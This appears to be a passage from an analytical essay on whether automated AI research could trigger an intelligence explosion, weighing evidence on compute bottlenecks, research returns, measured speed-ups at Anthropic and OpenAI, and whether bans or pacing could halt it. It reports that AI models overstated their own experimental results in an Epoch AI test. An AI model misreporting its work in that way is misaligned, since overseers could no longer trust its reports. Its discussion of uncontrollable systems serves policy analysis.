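The two models lead to opposite answers because one uses computing power as the input and the other uses large experiments, and their prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level relative to wages, while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment as large as the largest training run is then ten times more expensive relative to wages. In the companies' accounts, wages took a shrinking share of spending. If computing power is the input, companies shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But large experiments were getting more expensive, so if they are the input, the shift suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

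Whether AI can set off a software explosion depends on which model is right. If σ is above 1, it can, as long as the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research. If σ is below 1, the benefit of extra labour is capped, and an explosion with fixed computing power would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

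They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ if the input is computing power | σ if the input is large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

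Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 is on the other side of their threshold. The threshold can also mislead, because at 0.89 AI could still improve enormously before growth eventually stopped accelerating. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.89 caps research output at about 325 times its present level, and a million times as much labour would raise output about 76-fold.

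The data have serious gaps. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research computing power. They assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

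An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The second model is especially vulnerable because its main input is the ratio of research to training computing power, which the assumption fixes for the whole period. The estimate therefore contains no independent information about how many large experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong".

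The sample also ends before AI did much research. It can show how companies responded as they hired more people, but not what would happen if AI multiplied the research workforce by a thousand.

### How large experiments have to be

Davidson observes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though companies can run fewer experiments near the frontier. This is evidence against a σ close to zero, because with a σ that low, progress should have slowed no matter how many people the companies hired.

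Davidson also argued that better algorithms let the same computers run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms also improve the largest models, so the number of experiments the computers can run at the new frontier stays the same. Davidson's argument holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not if the experiments must keep up with the frontier.

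Davidson also co-wrote a September 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues), with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and more research might improve these extrapolations.

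Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the training used.

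This weakens the case for a bottleneck, because in Whitfill and Wu's second model, large experiments become scarce when training runs grow faster than research budgets. If each new leading model no longer has to be much larger than the last, a company that buys more chips can run more full-scale experiments. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company can use chips it doesn't need for final training runs to find better algorithms. A chip shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress even if final training runs stay small.

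Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a second September 2026 review, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining improves by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If this difference is inherent to how AI works, algorithms would improve more slowly once companies stopped adding chips. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they planned large runs. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for and find different algorithms. The historical data are consistent with both explanations.

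All of this evidence bears on the speed claim and on any dated claim that assumes software will improve faster than companies can build factories. It has little bearing on the eventual claim, because even a σ of zero describes only what happens while computing power stays fixed.

Experiments could settle much of the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the second model is right, doubling the researchers alone should barely speed up progress. Laboratories should repeat the experiment with larger models, because the disagreement is about whether research needs more computing power as frontier models grow.

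### Whether returns are high enough

Even with enough chips, research could get harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they say this conclusion relies on limited data and simplified models. They use Eth and Davidson's version of r, in which an explosion requires r to be above 1. An earlier study of three fields of AI research produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

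These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three fields is clearly above the threshold. The estimates may be too high because, as Forethought warned, some of the apparent gains from research may really be gains from chips. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining and the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

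Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at these levels and nothing else gets in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They average the values for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

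However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should keep the increase below double. If λ is 0.7 and β is about 0.5, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A good estimate of r alone would therefore help show whether a software explosion is possible, but not when it would happen.

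Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort again, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

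To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point, making the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

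The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of development. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, and the 9 per cent gain would exceed it.

The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the gain over the last four would be 17 per cent per point, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

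Their calculation is evidence that an explosion had not begun by the middle of 2026. It is much weaker evidence against one in 2028, and hardly any evidence against one eventually. Improving the calculation would require laboratories to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI to do research. The most useful figure would be how much each new model speeds up research compared with the last one, ideally measured in a randomised trial.

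One test found sharply diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human contributors, who needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take the ones within reach and find little by searching further. The result suggests that running more copies of the same model won't sustain an explosion, but it doesn't show whether a better model could find improvements that this one missed. METR could find out by giving each new model the same task and measuring how much more spending it takes before progress stops.

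### Training data and uneven progress

Chan and colleagues project that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already partly substitute for this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, such feedback may come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

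A shortage of data might therefore hold back other abilities while barely affecting AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the near term. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which one ability amplifies itself and the others don't keep up.

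If that happened, AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superintelligent, since superintelligence requires abilities across cognitive tasks. The speed claim would then be false, even though AI research had accelerated as predicted. The gap might still close later, because such an AI might discover an algorithm that learns from far less data. Developers could look for early signs of this gap by checking whether each gain in training efficiency still raises scores as much as before in fields with slow feedback.

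Uneven progress can also occur within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by just under half. While AI was improving the first process, progress would speed up and might look like the beginning of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It would end unless AI also learned to improve the second process.

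### Giving AI the whole job

AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI is also getting better at some of the judgement that Lambert expects to remain with people. In a comparison of research decisions at Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers 50 per cent of the time, and a model from April 2026 beat them 64 per cent.

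AI has done much worse at carrying out whole projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even with prior knowledge of the human method.

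This is a hard standard, because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work, and many human researchers who tried to invent something comparable would presumably fail too. A fair comparison would give human researchers the same task and budget without telling them the answer. Still, the overstated results are a bad sign for a feedback loop without people in it, because each generation of AI would build on the last one's mistakes.

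Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from papers that people had written but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Salvaggio, who cites this study against predictions of rapid self-improvement, notes that the agents also responded poorly to feedback.

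Both results fit Narayanan's view that automating tasks is different from automating research. They count against forecasts that depended on AI doing research alone by mid-2026. Two questions and one training method can't show much about what AI will be able to do in five years, so the results have little bearing on the eventual claim. They would bear on the speed claim only if much more capable models still had the same weakness.

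The best way to find out is to repeat both tests with each new generation of models, using methods and papers too recent for the models to know. If the share of the human gain that models achieve rises from 15 per cent towards 100, the difficulty of inventing new methods only caused a delay. If the share stays low while models improve at everything else, that difficulty is the persistent bottleneck the sceptics' argument requires.

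### The speed-up at Anthropic

Tests of agents don't show how fast a whole laboratory is progressing. To study this, METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

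Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

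METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of it, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, it would have been progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate without AI. That would mean AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

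Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. They may have exaggerated, or, as the sceptics would expect, much of the gain may have been lost to steps that AI hasn't sped up.

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 per cent figure is therefore an informed judgement that readers have to take on trust. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. This objection limits how far the result extends to research without clear answers, but it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which covers only well-specified tasks.

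Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) reaches a similar conclusion about how soon recursive self-improvement could arrive.

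It is less clear whether the acceleration will compound. Epoch AI had found an earlier speed-up of about 90 per cent, dated to April 2024, which was almost as large as the one at Anthropic. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. AI did little AI research at the time, so a speed-up of this size doesn't require a feedback loop. The earlier speed-up didn't compound either, as the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line from September 2024, by 14 points a year.

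The Anthropic result therefore gives real support to claims that an explosion will happen within a few years, and modest support to the speed claim. It only slightly raises the probability that an explosion will eventually happen, since AI could double the pace of research once and then never speed it up again.

Another year of data would be far more informative. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, the year to October 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again, it will bring roughly four. Even measurements as rough as METR's should show the difference. Anthropic would also have to publish enough about its chips and staff for outsiders to rule out other causes.

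### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's data show a much larger break in the trend. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Under standard scaling laws, one would expect a slowdown instead.

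AI might have caused the break by helping to find better training methods, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Its models would then have benefited from two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power at nearly the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but treats it as the default until someone offers a better one.

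If gw is right, the slow years made the later fall look steeper than it was, and the average over the whole period since 2022 is a better guide to the underlying trend. That average is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times.

The loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, because a model can improve greatly without any fall in its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

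A break in the trend of a model's loss may not appear in its measured capabilities. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning.

The break in the loss is relevant mainly to claims that give a date. Pachocki thinks AI could help to produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A sevenfold acceleration would make this much more believable if AI had caused it, but would be hardly any evidence for it if companies were clearing a backlog. The break is even weaker evidence that AI will eventually be able to sustain its own improvement, because companies can clear a backlog whether or not that ever happens.

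OpenAI's next few models should help to distinguish the two explanations. If the company was working through a backlog, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. If AI-driven research is the cause, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it has since February, even if computing power doesn't grow any faster. To tell which is right, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI used to train each model and which of the improvements came from AI.

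## Whether people could stop it for good

Better data on chips and algorithms would show whether developers can set off an intelligence explosion. Even if they can, companies could decide not to, or governments could forbid it.

A ban could outlast any shortage, but it could also end much more suddenly. A chip shortage gives people a reason to end it, because whoever builds the next factory can sell everything it makes. A ban also tempts people to break it, but governments can keep enforcing it for as long as they want. The end could be sudden because a legislature can repeal a law in a day, while a new factory takes years to build.

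### The likeliest obstacle

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters, such as unwillingness and prohibition, are the most likely obstacles. This follows fairly naturally from his definitions, since he assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. He also expects resources to last, so a lack of motivation is the main thing left that could stop capable people, apart from a disaster.

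Designers could also give the first AI systems a strong aversion to creating successors, as Chalmers suggested. People could then study each generation before allowing the next, which would deliberately delay an intelligence explosion. Chalmers called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and thought it very far from foolproof.

Chalmers thought it entirely possible that governments would actively prevent AI+, but "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". He supported this doubt with an argument he had heard at West Point, that the US government would fear Chinese AI+ far more than its own.

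### Restraint in late 2026

American voters have begun to resist the data centres that AI needs. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and 40 passed (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). In Texas, the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

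These votes can stop individual projects, but a developer who has to cancel one may build in another town or country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Companies could meet those objections by paying for their own clean power, which would not make superintelligence less likely.

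Many AI developers want a way to slow down because of what they are building. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option of delaying development and did not ask anyone to stop it.

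Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI in general. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in tension with Anthropic's position in June, when it became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can support creating such a mechanism without wanting to use it yet, but the mechanism is useless if pausing is infeasible.

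The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to an intelligence explosion. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This would set a legal minimum time between generations. Chalmers's 49 generations, each 10 per cent better than the last, would take at least eight to twelve years. But if each generation were 50 per cent better, a hundredfold rise would need only twelve generations and take at least two to three years.

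Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving capabilities, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

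The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the rise of AI, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

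Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that Anthropic would lose a good part of any lead. The pause could still delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, too short to affect even most claims that set a date. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move could slow Anthropic more, depending on how many people move and for how long.

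Congress could make restraint compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

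The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt development, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring nearly three years' worth of progress at the old rate. Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down, with little preparation.

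Most of this restraint is meant as a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's researchers said in July that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and proposed a delay until 2040. But Lifland, one of those researchers, wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If nobody ever learned how, the delay would become permanent.

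### Technologies people have held back

The research group AI Impacts has studied technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases where people held back because of a harm that would not directly affect the person deciding, so it excludes technologies that merely lose money.

People once called human reproductive cloning unstoppable. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, *WIRED* magazine spent several years arguing that human cloning was the future. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that supporters said a "rogue lab" or China would do the research if the US government didn't fund it. Chinese scientists did announce in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has ever shown that a cloned baby exists. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning,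 but the United States has no federal ban, so law can't be the whole explanation. Most people also find the idea repugnant, the risks to the child are serious, and few would gain much from it.

Supersonic passenger flight stopped mainly because of cost. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel to carry about a hundred people. Noise also led the United States to ban civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the best routes. President Trump ordered regulators to lift that ban in 2025, but no airline has yet resumed supersonic flights. Lifting the ban doesn't make the aircraft cheap, but if engineers find a way to do so, Concorde's retirement will have begun a long delay rather than a permanent end to supersonic passenger flight.

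Law and cost are hard to separate in the case of nuclear power. American builders started no new plants between 1978 and 2013. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight made construction in the United States ten times more expensive. Plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so the industry learned less. Even if a government repealed a rule quickly, the industry could therefore take many years to recover.

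Scientists can hold back a technology without a law. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits worth trillions of dollars a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. But the taboo on studying it collapsed quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

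A fifth case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards hold these trials back, and AI Impacts notes that they take the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly but get little credit for one that goes well. A regulator with the same incentives might be very slow to approve superintelligence.

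| Technology | Has the halt lasted? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes, since 1997 | Taste and law, with little to gain |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Yes, since 2003 | Cost, with some help from law |
| New nuclear plants in the United States | For 35 years, though few have followed | Law, which raised the cost |
| Geoengineering | Yes for deployment, no for research | Taste |
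| Human challenge trials | Mostly, but some go ahead | Taste, enforced through ethics boards |

The cases show that people don't always build whatever is possible and valuable, but they are weaker evidence that people could resist building superintelligence. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that people were strongly tempted in these cases is that it's unclear who could have captured the benefits. An oil company can't charge the world for a cooler climate, for example, but AI companies already sell what they make.

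A ban on superintelligence would also have to be enforced more reliably than bans on other technologies, because a single breach might produce a system powerful enough to prevent anyone from restoring the ban. Other bans can survive a breach. If a country builds one nuclear plant despite a ban, the danger is roughly that of one plant. When a Chinese researcher altered the genes of human embryos that became babies, the authorities arrested him, and almost nobody has followed him.

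AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, resistance to geoengineering and to challenge trials both start in 1974 and continue to the present. People have only been able to observe these halts for about 50 years, and some could last much longer, so 50 years shouldn't be treated as a typical lifespan. But AI Impacts searched for technologies that people resisted, so its cases don't show how often resistance works.

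### Whether competition makes every halt temporary

The main argument that a halt can't last is that a single company or country could break it. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value racing alone at 4, both stopping at 3, both racing at 2, and stopping alone at 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, even though both would get 3 if they both stopped.

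Vinge thought a ban would only hand the technology to somebody else. The Ming dynasty's decision to stop its treasure fleets in the early 1400s offers some support for this. According to AI Impacts, the decision delayed colonialism by about 50 years, but other powers later sent fleets of their own. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it stopped alone for two years.

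The result depends on the numbers, however. If the companies came to believe that racing alone would probably end in a disaster that also destroyed them, they might value it at 2.5 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to stop if it expected the other to stop, since both stopping is worth 3, but would still race if it expected the other to race. A halt could then last without either company acting against its own interests, as long as each could check what the other was doing.

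Checking should be easier for AI than for many technologies. AI Impacts points out that leading models need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track, and that at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A government could hardly hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. It could more easily hide what the computers are doing, because a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine.

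Better algorithms would gradually make the computers easier to hide as well. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs a huge data centre today would need about 59,000 times less computing power after ten years. AI Impacts replies that money and talent would leave the field during a long pause, so algorithms would improve much more slowly. At 1.5 times a year, the model would need only about 58 times less computing power after ten years. This is a good reply if the halt covers research, but if it covers only large training runs, thousands of researchers could spend those ten years looking for ways to do without such runs.

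AI Impacts also argues that when one country crushes a centre of innovation, the work usually doesn't move abroad, because such centres are hard to build. Countries that ignore international rules are better at copying a technology than at inventing it. This is less reassuring for AI, because China already has companies close to the frontier, so an agreement would have to include it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slowing China down might protect a delay of months, but it can't make a halt permanent.

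Amodei hopes that competition will also spread restraint. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. A practice that helps a company recruit may spread this way, but a decision to stop building more capable models would be much harder to copy, because a company that stopped could lose its customers to rivals.

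Agreements can last, but countries can also violate them in secret. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. Still, only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

Even a small chance of failure each year adds up. If a halt has a 2 per cent chance of ending in any year, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. This is the most persuasive version of the argument that every halt is temporary, but it assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If the chance started at 2 per cent and fell by a twentieth of its value each year as people grew used to the halt, the halt would have about a 67 per cent chance of lasting forever.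 If the chance rose each year because better algorithms made the halt harder to enforce, the halt would almost certainly end.

Some people think only a worldwide police state could enforce a permanent ban. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because every institution has to convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. Chalmers suggested that AI+ systems, which are more intelligent than humans, might be able to prevent further progress themselves. They might enforce a ban more reliably than people could, but people would first have to build them and trust them with the job.

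People could therefore stop an intelligence explosion for good, but nobody alive today could guarantee that the halt would last. They could only make each renewal of it more likely. A halt could also become permanent if something else ended AI development while the halt was in force, as in the earlier calculation of competing outcomes.

### What a delay is worth

A delay can be valuable even if an explosion follows, because it gives researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, apparently without an international slowdown. Lifland thinks people are many years from knowing how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days will be far too short, although it would give governments practice at enforcing a delay.

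Institutions need time as well. A three-day delay wouldn't help a legislature, but an 18-month delay would allow the SAFE AI Act's main measures to take effect. People could also end a longer halt if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas they might not be able to reverse the decision to build a superintelligence that they couldn't control.

Stopping AI development would make people wait for its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. AI Impacts quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. But he gave more than a 50 per cent chance that within a century without AI, people would end up dead or "careening towards Venezuela". AI Impacts thinks this is far too pessimistic, because medicine, energy and other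 industries would keep improving without superintelligence. Alexander did support short, carefully designed pauses.

A simple calculation shows how much a delay must lower the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise brings great benefits until a century from now. Building it now gives an expected 80 years of benefits. A one-year delay leaves at most 99 years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by more than about 8.9 points. The required reductions would be smaller if we counted benefits beyond the century, and larger if we gave extra weight to people who would die before new cures arrived.

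The value of a delay also depends on what it stops. If companies postponed large training runs but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, they would build up a backlog, as OpenAI may have done before its loss began to fall fast. Capabilities might jump when training resumed, leaving people less time to react. A limit on the computing power companies can use for AI research, which the AI Futures Project favours, would slow the growth of that backlog.

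## What well-known critiques show when judged this way

Between 2011 and 2017, several well-known technologists and computer scientists argued that an intelligence explosion was far off, unlikely or impossible. AI has changed enough since then to test some of what they said. Four questions help to show how much a critique proves:

1. Does it attack the eventual claim, the dated claim or the speed claim?
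2. If its facts are right, do they change the date, the pace, the ceiling or whether an explosion is possible at all?
3. Could AI remove the obstacle itself, using only the abilities it would have while the obstacle was still in place?
4. What would people have expected to see if an explosion were coming?

Critics often illustrate an argument with a problem that computers can't yet solve. The argument may still be right even if computers later solve the problem and the example no longer works.

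### The complexity brake

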